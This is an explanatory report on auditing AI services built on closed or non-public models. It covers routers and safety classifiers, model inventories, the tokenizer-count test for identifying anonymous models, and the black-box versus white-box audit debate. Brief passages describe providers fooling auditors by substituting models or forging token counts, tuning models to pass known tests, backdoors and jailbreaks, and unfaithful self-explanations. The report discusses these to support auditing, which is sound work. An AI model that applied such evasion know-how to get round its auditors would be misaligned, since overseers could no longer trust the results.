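# Auditing AI services whose models are closed or not public

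## What a served AI system is and who can see inside it

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes with them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open models, explains that training produces the weights and that they hold what the model has learned. Few users handle the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends text to an endpoint, the address for requests to a named model or service, and an answer comes back. The served system is everything between the request and the answer: one or more models, software that chooses among them, safety checks, hidden instructions and the machines that run it all.

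The everyday word "model" obscures much of this. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) observes that, with OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the public came to treat safety mechanisms and deployment machinery as part of the model itself. The difference matters to auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet stated criteria. An audit that sends questions to a chatbot evaluates the whole served system, and a bad answer could come from any part of it.

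### The path of one request

When a user asks a chatbot app whether two medicines are safe to take together, the company adds its own text, the system prompt, before the question. Most users never see this text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes the prompts for its apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes one from April 2026 that gives the model its name, rules on tone and formatting, and instructions for medical, legal and financial topics. The company may also add reminders later, for instance when a conversation grows long or an automatic check triggers one. Updates to these prompts do not apply to Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the models. An auditor who tests through the API therefore tests a somewhat different system from the one app users have.

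A safety classifier then checks the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. When the first model is blocked or unavailable, a fallback passes the request to a second model. Classifiers make mistakes, and companies retrain them. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The question about medicines might have gone to a weaker model in July and to Fable 5 itself a month later, although neither model had changed.

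If the request passes, a router picks the model that will handle it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of both models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the routing rule changes over time. A survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), also describes systems that let one model answer first, then pass the question to another if the answer looks poor or the model's confidence is low.

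The chosen model then writes its answer, and a second check may stop it, sometimes after the user has read the opening lines. What happens next depends on the product and the reason for the block. In the Claude apps, Anthropic by default reruns most blocked Fable requests on a less capable Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. Developers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a blocked request ends with a code giving the reason. A service could leave out such labels, and its users would then have to judge from the answer alone which model wrote it.

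### Open-weight, closed and non-public models

Auditors need to sort the models on this path by what outsiders can do with them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Outsiders can query a closed model but cannot download or inspect it. They cannot query a non-public model on its own.

Users usually access even open-weight models through someone else's machines. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* distinguishes the developers who train a model from the providers who offer it through an endpoint. Several providers can serve the same weights, each with its own hidden instructions and cost-saving measures.

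Some models are non-public because they never leave the company that develops them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that develops it. It notes that such systems often run with reduced safeguards, and that some are "helpful-only" versions designed to comply with any request. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects to limiting the term to models available only in-house, because staff may use a model for safety research or to generate training data while the public uses it too. It calls for disclosure of that internal work whether or not the public also uses the model, and prefers the term "unreleased" for models that nobody outside has. Unreleased models count as non-public here. A model on public sale still counts as closed or open-weight,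 however much its developer also uses it in-house.

Other non-public models reach the public only as unnamed parts of a service. The safety classifiers described above usually work this way. They act on a user's request, but the user cannot query them separately. One service can contain all three kinds of model, such as a closed model for most questions, an open-weight model for those that need little compute, and a non-public model for a purpose the company does not disclose.

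### What an auditor can see

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal computations. Casper and colleagues also count the ability to train the model further as white-box access. Outside-the-box access covers documents, data, logs and staff knowledge about how the company built and deployed the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists routing policies, system prompts and system logs among the things a company might open to an auditor.

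Having one of these kinds of access does not necessarily mean having the others. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but may not have any documents about its training. A regulator might hold many documents without having the weights.

Some endpoints return more than text, and the most useful addition is the log probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The log probability is the logarithm of that probability. It is zero for a token that is certain and more negative for less likely tokens. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a long text is easy to score by adding the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model writes a two-token answer and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The log probabilities are about −0.11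 and −0.69, and their sum, −0.80, corresponds to a probability of 0.45 for the whole answer. Another model might write the same two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, for a sum of −1.20. An auditor can use this difference even though the text is identical.

Casper and colleagues class access to a model's token probabilities as grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box access. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) records that in March 2025 OpenAI returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while Anthropic returned none.

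### Three separate unknowns

An auditor of a served system may not know which model answered, what data its developer trained it on, or how it behaves on untested inputs. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though people often group all three under the complaint that the system is a "black box".

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine knows exactly which model is running. The weights do not list the training documents, so the auditor may still not know what data the model was trained on. A full list of that data from the developer would not show which model a provider's endpoint currently runs.

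Auditors cannot test most inputs, even when they know both the model and its data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so any test set covers only a tiny fraction of them. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors with black-box access have to use rules of thumb to guess which inputs matter. These auditors also cannot study the parts of the system separately. If the chatbot refuses the question about medicines, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the two need different fixes. Companies also keep adjusting models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

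### Why asking the model is weak evidence

Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to learn which model answered, because a language model has no built-in means of looking up its own name. It produces a likely answer from its training and from the text it is given, which may include the name. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers who want Claude to identify itself correctly to write the model's name into the prompt. A correct answer may therefore only repeat what the prompt says.

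Early on, models often misidentified themselves. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that seven of 27 models did so. Google's Gemini-Pro, for example, answered in Chinese that it was Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Because these models wrote quite differently from the models they named, the researchers concluded that they had made up the false identities and attributed the errors to this rather than to copying.

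Newer models are better at identifying themselves, but the improvement is uneven. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid the identity question inside stories, puzzles and pictures and put it to 16 models. Depending on the model, 0% to 82% of conversations included a directly stated wrong identity. That rate fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen, both Chinese model families. Since the prompts were built to cause confusion, ordinary users probably see fewer errors. But errors can be common even with plain questions. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, reached a DeepSeek model through its developer's official endpoint, and it called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. A wrong name therefore does not prove that a provider has substituted another model.

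However, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. None gave its exact model name, which auditors often need because a provider can save money by serving a smaller model from the same family. Cai and colleagues asked models about their size and numerical precision and got correct answers less than 5% of the time.

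All of this assumes that the provider is not trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive provider can write the advertised name into the system prompt, and when Tian did this, every substitute model gave that name. An answer is evidence of the genuine model only to the extent that the genuine model gives it more often than a substitute would. Here both give it every time, so an auditor who began with a 10% suspicion of substitution should still have a 10% suspicion afterwards. Cai and colleagues describe another evasion, in which the provider recognizes stock questions such as "What model are you?" and sends only those to the genuine model. Routing can mislead an auditor even when the provider is honest, because the router may send a short question about identity and the next, harder question to different models.

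### An invented service

A hypothetical company sells one assistant under one name, but three different models answer its users. The company keeps the rule that assigns requests to models secret and doesn't label which model wrote each answer.

| Model | Kind | Share of requests | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | 80% | Query it through its own endpoint |
| B | Open-weight | 18% | Download the weights and run a copy |
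| C | Non-public | 2% | Reach it only through the assistant, without knowing when |

The shares describe the combined traffic of all users, and an auditor's questions may be divided differently. For example, if the secret rule sends only legal questions to C, an auditor could ask a thousand questions about medicine and none would reach it.

C is also easy to miss in an average. Out of 10,000 typical requests, 200 go to C. Suppose A and B never give a harmful answer and C gives one in half of its responses. The assistant then gives 100 harmful answers, a rate of 1%. An auditor who looks only at that rate cannot distinguish this assistant from one in which every model gives a harmful answer to 1% of its requests.

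## Listing the models behind a service

To audit a served system, an auditor needs a list of the models in it. The auditor uses the list to work out which models to test, whose terms cover the data that users type in, and which open-weight copies might help with later checks. Companies rarely publish a complete list, so an outside auditor has to assemble one from product documents, price lists, archived web pages and measurements, and some entries will stay blank.

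### Building the inventory

Each entry should record what a component does, its name and version, the evidence for that name, the date of the evidence, and one of three marks. "Declared" means the company running the service, or the model's developer, has named the component. "Inferred" means the auditor worked out the name from other evidence. "Unknown" means the auditor cannot name the component that does, or may do, the job. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes a similar scheme by a practitioner, Reed, with the grades "confirmed", "inferred" and "unknown". "Declared" is safer than "confirmed" because a company can name one model and serve another, and checking a declared name takes separate tests.

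The inventory should cover everything that can change an answer. That includes the router, the safety classifiers and any fallback model, such as the one that takes over blocked requests in the Claude apps. If a company built its model on someone else's, the base model needs its own entry.

Take the invented assistant from the previous section. Suppose that the company's documentation names only model A, and that the auditor finds a licence notice for model B in the app. The first version of the inventory might look like this:

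| What it does | Name | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers requests | A | Declared | Company documentation |
| Answers requests | B | Inferred | Licence notice in the app |
| May answer requests | ? | Unknown | The company has not ruled out further models |
| Chooses the model | ? | Unknown | Two models behind one name need some rule |
| Checks requests | ? | Unknown | The app refuses some requests in identical wording |

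Model C is listed here only as a blank entry. Without that entry, an auditor would have a list of two models and no reason to look for the third, which handles 2% of requests.

### Routers and orchestrators

ChatGPT has had a router since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. An auditor can take five declared entries from the GPT-5 system card: the four models and the router described in the previous section. The share of requests each model handles remains unknown.

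All of these entries are dated August 2025. OpenAI has since released several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so an inventory made in December 2026 cannot copy the old list. The auditor records the current models as "unknown" until a current OpenAI document shows which models are in ChatGPT and which users still get automatic routing.

OpenAI's router chooses among OpenAI's own models, but an orchestrator can send work to models from several companies. One example is Fugu, which the Japanese company Sakana AI launched in June 2026. The launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, describes a language model trained to call other models, including copies of itself, behind a single endpoint.

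Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes how Fugu chooses a model. In the standard version, a small added component reads the orchestrator's internal state and scores every model in the pool. The system then sends the request to one of them before the orchestrator generates any text. It chooses again at each turn, so a long job can move back and forth between models. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Fugu alternated between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, bringing in Claude at critical debugging points.

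Fugu Ultra, the more expensive version, writes a plan of up to five steps, assigns each step to a model, and decides which earlier results that model may see. For one trivia question about a computer game, it had Google's Gemini and a GPT model each attempt an answer, then gave both attempts to Gemini to merge. Both attempts were partly wrong, but the merged answer was right. Such an answer can't be attributed to a single model, so the inventory should note that several models can contribute to one response.

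The technical report names three members of the pool: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It introduces them with the word "includes", so the list is partial. It gives routing shares only for benchmarks, so an auditor can't learn from it how a customer's ordinary traffic is divided. GPT-5.5 handled most of Terminal Bench and Gemini most of a set of graduate-level science questions, while Fugu Ultra divided a broad academic exam fairly evenly among the three.

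According to Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, users of standard Fugu can exclude particular models from the pool in their account settings to meet data, privacy or compliance requirements. Fugu Ultra's pool is fixed because Sakana AI relies on the whole pool for Ultra's performance. The newer Fugu Max also has a fixed pool, according to the API documentation, *Models*, in which Sakana AI asks enterprise customers with special requirements to get in touch.

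Blog posts claim that Fugu never names the model that answered, and Sakana AI's own documents support this. According to the product page's FAQ, routing information "is not exposed by design" because the choice of models is proprietary. The API documentation lists the usage data returned with each Fugu Ultra response. This data separates the tokens in the visible exchange from those used for orchestration, but has no field for the name of a worker model. Customers can tell from a large orchestration count that an answer took a lot of hidden work, but not which models did it.

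Standard Fugu's menu for excluding models has to list them, so an auditor with an account should be able to copy the pool from it. If the settings allow the auditor to exclude every model except one, the auditor will know which model handles the requests, but will be testing a configuration that few customers use.

A customer's bill is weak evidence of which models handled a request. Sakana AI's *Pricing* sets the charge for standard Fugu at the underlying model's normal rate when one model is active, and at the most expensive model's rate when several are. The product page explains that the rate depends on which models are in the customer's pool, so a customer with three models in the pool pays the highest rate even for a request that the cheapest one handled. From 5 January 2027, Sakana AI will charge flat rates regardless of the models involved, so the bill will no longer provide even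 this evidence.

The same product name can also refer to different versions over time. "Fugu Ultra" in an API request currently means version 2.0, and the three names in the June report may not apply to it. Sakana AI now describes Ultra's pool as consisting of open and specialized models. It names three models that it leaves out (Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) but does not list the ones it includes. The pool is "fixed" only in the sense that customers cannot change it. Sakana AI can change it, and expects to update Fugu about two weeks after a new frontier model comes out. An auditor should request a numbered version wherever one exists and record that number in the inventory. Sakana AI scheduled a numbered version of standard Fugu for 1 December 2026, while the plain name "fugu" continues to refer to the latest release.

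### Products built on another company's model

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, released its model Composer 2 in March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented it as a new model from Cursor and did not name an outside base model. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user asked whether Composer 2 was a version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other users had reportedly seen a model name suggesting this in the address that the software used for its requests. The user also quoted Kimi's licence, which requires large commercial products to display the Kimi name prominently.

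The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) includes a 21 March update confirming the reports of a Kimi base, and an estimate by Cursor employee Lee Robinson that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from it. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek. Moonshot said the arrangement was an authorized commercial partnership through another company, Fireworks AI, so the omission is not evidence that Cursor took the model without permission.

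Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. It describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, and says Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other internal tests. A later article, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, reports that Composer 2.5 has the same base.

An auditor keeping an inventory would have left the base model blank at first in March, marked it as inferred once users found the model name, and changed it to "declared" when Cursor confirmed it. The base model, Kimi K2.5, should have a separate entry from Composer 2. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of code and then used reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward that updated all of its parameters. An auditor can download Kimi K2.5, but that doesn't provide access to Composer 2, and a harmful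 answer from one is weak evidence about the other. Knowing the base is still useful because it shows that Moonshot handled some of the training data and provides a candidate for comparison in later tests.

### How much companies disclose

Cursor's omission fits a wider pattern of limited transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 developers of large general-purpose models against 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

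Part of the fall may come from changes in the scoring. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, so the averages are not quite comparable. But there are other signs of a decline. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, and some developers stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

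For an inventory, the scores on basic facts about the model matter more than the overall average. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six companies that earned no points in this category: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. One indicator covers a model's size, architecture, components, and types of input and output, so a company can fail it and still disclose some of these facts, as OpenAI did when it described the parts of GPT-5.

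Open weights do not guarantee much disclosure. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 on the Index, although both let anyone download their models. The Index covers 13 model developers, not including Cursor or Sakana AI. Auditors have no comparable score for products built from other companies' models.

### Identifying an anonymous model

Companies sometimes release models under codenames, without naming themselves, on platforms such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface. They may reveal themselves weeks later or never. Xi counted 20 such releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026. One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. It was free and accepted images as well as text. OpenRouter described its provider only as a third party who wished to remain anonymous. Users tried about 300 times to make the model identify itself but got no credible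 answer.

Xi, an independent researcher, proposes a protocol with four stages, numbered 0 to 3. It relies mainly on how a company has set up a model, because a model's refusal to discuss its settings does not hide them.

Stage 0 recovers the settings the platform listed at launch. The auditor looks for archived copies of the model's page, for example in the Internet Archive, and the stage fails if there are none. From the archived page, the auditor notes the context window (how much text the model can take in at once), the longest answer the model can give, its reasoning controls, and whether it accepts images, audio or video. The auditor needs the launch settings because companies change them later. The anonymous preview Ox Alpha started with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, and the product that later replaced it had 1,310,720. Someone who compared the two would see a mismatch and might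 wrongly conclude that they were different models.

Stage 1 compares the launch settings with the platform's whole catalogue. OpenRouter had 422 entries on 23 August 2026. Of these, 48 had the same context window as Ox Alpha, and six of those also had the same maximum output of 131,072 tokens. Three of the six had the same reasoning controls, and only one of the three accepted the same types of input.

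The protocol carries forward the six entries rather than the one, because the one appears to be Ox Alpha's own entry, which identifies nothing. According to Xi's details, the group of three consisted of Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an entry called "glm-latest", where GLM is the model family of the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ox Alpha's page listed video input and the public GLM entry did not. The useful result is that, out of 422 entries, only the two GLM entries shared Ox Alpha's context window, output limit and reasoning controls.

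### The tokenizer test

Stage 2 tests whether the anonymous model's tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens, splits it the same way as a candidate's. Developers often use one tokenizer for a whole generation of models, and other developers' tokenizers usually split the same text differently. An auditor can't see the splits, but many endpoints report how many tokens each prompt contained, because customers pay by the token.

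The reported number includes hidden text that the service adds before the user's prompt. Suppose that the hidden text at one endpoint is h₁ tokens long and at another h₂, and that both use the same tokenizer, which cuts the auditor's prompt into t tokens. The difference between the two reported counts is

(h₁ + t) − (h₂ + t) = h₁ − h₂.

If the two endpoints use the same tokenizer, the prompt adds the same number of tokens to both counts, so the difference between the counts is h₁ − h₂ whatever the auditor sends. If the tokenizers differ, the prompt has t₁ tokens at one endpoint and t₂ at the other, and the difference becomes (h₁ − h₂) + (t₁ − t₂), where t₁ − t₂ changes from text to text.

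Xi's counts for Ox Alpha and the model that it turned out to be, GLM-5.3-Flash, show the pattern:

| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long text in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long text in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

Ox Alpha's hidden text was probably 75 tokens longer. Before the reveal, when GLM-5.3-Flash was not yet public, Xi had found the same 75-token difference between Ox Alpha and both GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 on every retained prompt.

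Short prompts alone would have misled the auditor. Two tokenizers can easily cut a ten-word question into the same number of pieces by chance, and a long text gives them many more places to disagree. Xi tested five candidate endpoints with three short questions and then with a larger set of prompts:

| Candidate | Difference on short prompts | Range over all prompts | Same tokenizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
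| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 | Yes |
| Step-3.7-Flash | about 75 | 69 to 77 | No |
| Hy3 | about 72 | 68 to 77 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 | No |

On short prompts, all five looked like matches, but three of those matches were false. With the long texts included, only the two GLM models passed. The comparison is slightly unfair to short prompts, because Xi let the difference vary by up to two tokens on them and by none in the full test. Kimi K3 passed on short prompts only because of that allowance. Step-3.7-Flash better shows the weakness of short prompts, because it gave nearly the same number on them as the true family.

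A "retained prompt" is one for which the anonymous endpoint reports the same count on repeated tries. The auditor drops any other prompt for every candidate before looking at any results, because an auditor who dropped prompts after seeing the differences could make almost any candidate fit. In another run of 16 prompts, Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens for one prompt and then 20 on a repeat, while the candidates reported 30 each time. The first count fits the difference of 75, but the second does not. Xi dropped that prompt, and the other 15 prompts agreed.

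The test is better at ruling models out than at identifying them. If the difference varies, the tokenizers differ, the hidden text changes, or something between the auditor and the model has altered the counts, so the auditor should not report a match. A shared tokenizer would produce a constant difference, but two different tokenizers could in principle do so too. Xi gives no probability for such a coincidence and relies on having observed none among the candidates tested. The calculation also assumes that the service puts a fixed marker between its hidden text and the prompt, so that no token spans both.

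Even a correct match identifies only the model's family or generation. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both passed, and GLM-5.3-Flash still uses its predecessors' tokenizer despite having a new architecture. Xi had to go back to the settings in the catalogue to identify the version. The same arithmetic could help an auditor compare branded models like Composer 2 with open-weight candidates, but Xi has not tried it on such a product.

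### Behavioural probes and forged counts

In stage 3, the auditor tests the model's behaviour by asking about recent events to estimate when its knowledge ends, noting the wording of errors and refusals, trying the reasoning controls, and sending images, audio and video. The results can mislead, so Xi treats them only as supporting evidence. In the Ox Alpha case, for example, questions about recent events pointed to GLM-5, which is older than the model behind the codename.

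Answers are also unstable. Xi asked GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash eight questions from an existing identification tool, three times each. The answer changed between identical runs in 14 of the 16 model-question pairs. The style of the answers did not distinguish the two versions either.

A model's behaviour can also expose forged token counts. In a controlled experiment, Xi set up a service that claimed to run GLM-5.3, sent the requests to a Kimi model, and replaced the token counts with those of GLM. The tokenizer test found a constant difference of zero and accepted the false claim, but the model then identified itself as Kimi, which exposed the forgery. This check is fragile, because a forger who can rewrite token counts can also add a line to the system prompt telling the model to call itself GLM. As the previous section showed, substitute models tend to obey such a line.

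### How far the evidence goes

Xi's measurements of 23 August suggested that Ox Alpha was from Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 line. Three days later, Zhipu AI announced that it was GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights. Xi had identified the family and version line correctly but had not predicted the Flash variant, and does not count it as a success. The audit took about a hundred requests and would have cost a few cents at the model's later list price.

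The prediction was less isolated than a laboratory test would be. Xi credits Shrey, who sent more than 600 requests to Ox Alpha in a separate investigation, with first reporting the constant difference in token counts. Xi also did not publish a dated prediction before the announcement, so the evidence is a set of measurement files that Xi dated and kept. The protocol now advises auditors to publicly post a cryptographic fingerprint of their conclusion beforehand, so that readers don't have to trust the auditors' own dates.

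Xi also checked ten earlier releases whose developers later became known. In seven, the settings listed at launch matched the real model's official specification, allowing for rounding. Two others, Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, differed by about 0.1%, listing 1,048,576 tokens where the official figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is 1,047,576. The tenth, Polaris Alpha, listed 262,144 tokens, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5.1. Xi attributes that gap to changes between preview and release. None of the ten listings pointed to the wrong company.

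These ten cases show that launch listings were mostly accurate, but not that the protocol would have identified the models, because Xi knew the identities from the start and most of the pages already contained hints about them. The sample also leaves out every release without an archived page or a known developer. Even if the sample were random, finding no misleading listings among ten would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

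The cases are a good argument for Stage 0. In an early version of the study, Xi compared seven of the releases with the models currently on sale and found one exact match. Xi then compared them with specifications from the time of launch and found five.

The full protocol has therefore been tested by only one confirmed blind prediction, made by one author. Even a method that worked only one time in twenty could succeed on a single trial. All the anonymous models in the study were free, so nobody knows whether paid ones behave differently. The first two stages also depend on honest listings, and a company trying to mislead auditors could publish a false context window from the first day. For now, an identification by this method belongs under "inferred", with the level stated. On 23 August, Ox Alpha's family and version line would have been listed as inferred and its variant as unknown. After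 Zhipu AI's announcement, all three could be listed as declared.

### When to leave the name blank

Xi's protocol allows the result "cannot attribute", and an auditor should be willing to use it. A procedure that must always choose the best match from a catalogue will name a model even when the evidence barely narrows the options or the true model is not in the catalogue, as may be the case for an unreleased one. If Ox Alpha's context window had been the only clue, 48 entries would have matched. Picking one at random would have been right about 2% of the time at best, and the report would have looked just as definite as one based on good evidence.

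A wrong name in an inventory does more damage than a blank. The auditor might check the handling of user data against the wrong company's terms, or compare answers with the wrong reference model and mistake the differences for tampering. With a blank, readers can see that the model hasn't been identified, and the auditor knows what to request from the company.

Xi applied the first stage alone to three models that the platform had already withdrawn. For Cypher, it suggested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 line with medium confidence. For Owl, it gave a tentative direction that proved right when the model turned out to be LongCat-2.0. For Aurora, the only clue was a context window of 128,000 tokens, which was so common at the time that Xi declined to name a candidate. Xi reports that no later evidence contradicted that decision, but this is weak support for the method, since a method that always declined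 would also avoid contradiction. The result is useful only alongside cases where the same method named a model and was right.

Auditors sometimes lack the access they need to identify a model. Big Pickle has been on another platform, OpenCode Zen, since November 2025 and was still anonymous when Xi checked in late August 2026. Its context window of 200,000 tokens is consistent with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 but not with GLM-5.2, which has a window of a million. Xi could not run the tokenizer test because the available access did not return usable token counts. An inventory would list Big Pickle as unknown, with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 as the leading candidates, and note that the work stopped because the token counts were missing.

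## Choosing the access an audit needs

Token counts can help identify a model, but other audit questions require different access. An auditor may need only an account and a large number of requests to find out whether a service gives one group of users worse answers than another, but may need the weights to find out whether a model could help a determined expert plan a cyberattack. Deeper access takes time and money, and companies resist giving it, so the auditor should decide what question the audit should answer before asking for access.

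### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access has five limitations. One is that test sets miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) and harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. If an auditor sends 10,000 randomly chosen typical requests and gets no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. For a service with a million requests a day, that would be 300 harmful answers daily. The figure doesn't cover people who are trying to break the system, because they don't send typical requests.

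Black-box auditors also cannot study the parts of a system separately. Their results can mislead because they depend on which prompts the auditors choose. A model may pass a simple test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the bias.

Black-box access also makes it hard to explain a model's decisions. An auditor can change parts of an input and watch how the output changes, but this often fails to identify what caused a decision. The explanations a language model generates for its own answers also tend not to match how it reached them. Black-box tests give developers little help fixing the failures they find. A developer can train the model on the examples that failed, but this may leave the underlying problem in place.

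White-box access allows more powerful tests. An auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for prompts that cause failures. Training the model further on a few harmful examples can show whether dangerous abilities remain despite its safety training. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier cannot predict the user's politics from the model's internal state, that is stronger evidence against tailoring than any number of sample conversations. Outside-the-box access adds the developer's test results, so auditors can concentrate on what the developer has not tested. Auditors could do all of this without receiving the weights by running their analyses on the company's own machines.

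### The case for black-box audits

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, replied on her blog in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that all five points were wrong. She says she does not have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and checks how the system treated real people. She agrees that black-box auditors can't study components separately or say much about repairs, but she thinks neither is an auditor's job. In her view, an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, and one who was also paid to fix the problems would have a reason to look for fixable ones. She does not mind how a system reasons if it consistently passes a battery of discrimination tests, and she thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense.

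The two sides have different audits in mind. O'Neil gives Optum's health algorithm as an example of a system that might treat Black patients badly. Such a system makes the same kind of decision about many people and leaves a record of each decision. Casper and colleagues are also concerned with general-purpose models, whose worst failures may not have happened yet. A new model has no records of use, and an older model's records may not include any skilled attempts to misuse it.

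O'Neil's evidence also goes beyond black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. She gets records from the companies, or from regulators who insist on them, which counts as outside-the-box access. Someone with only an account on the invented assistant would have no records of how it treated other users. Her disagreement with Casper and colleagues is over whether it matters why a system passes its tests. Her position is strongest when the tests cover the system's actual use and the developer can't tune the system to them, and weaker for a chatbot that people keep using in new ways.

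Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a middle position and consider black-box access the minimum an audit needs. It provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, they argue, and lets the auditor test cases that have not come up yet. They also say the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the service treats an auditor's requests like anyone else's.

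### Measuring what access is worth

Until recently, this debate had few measurements to draw on. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of access with that of data and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied the access, data and computing power each probe had.

At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's output. The next level added the raw score behind the output or, for a language model, a summary of the log probabilities. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the one closest to the output. Data meant the number of queries, and computing power meant the number of parameters in the probe. The researchers ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks:

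| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness gaps.** The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

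gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers scored each probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the true gap. Larger probes reduced this error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

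This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which even a black-box auditor can see. The main difficulty is random sampling error. If an auditor simply compared 50 yes-or-no answers from each group in the example above, the standard error would be about 0.10, which is two thirds of the gap. With 5,000 answers from each group, it would be about 0.01.

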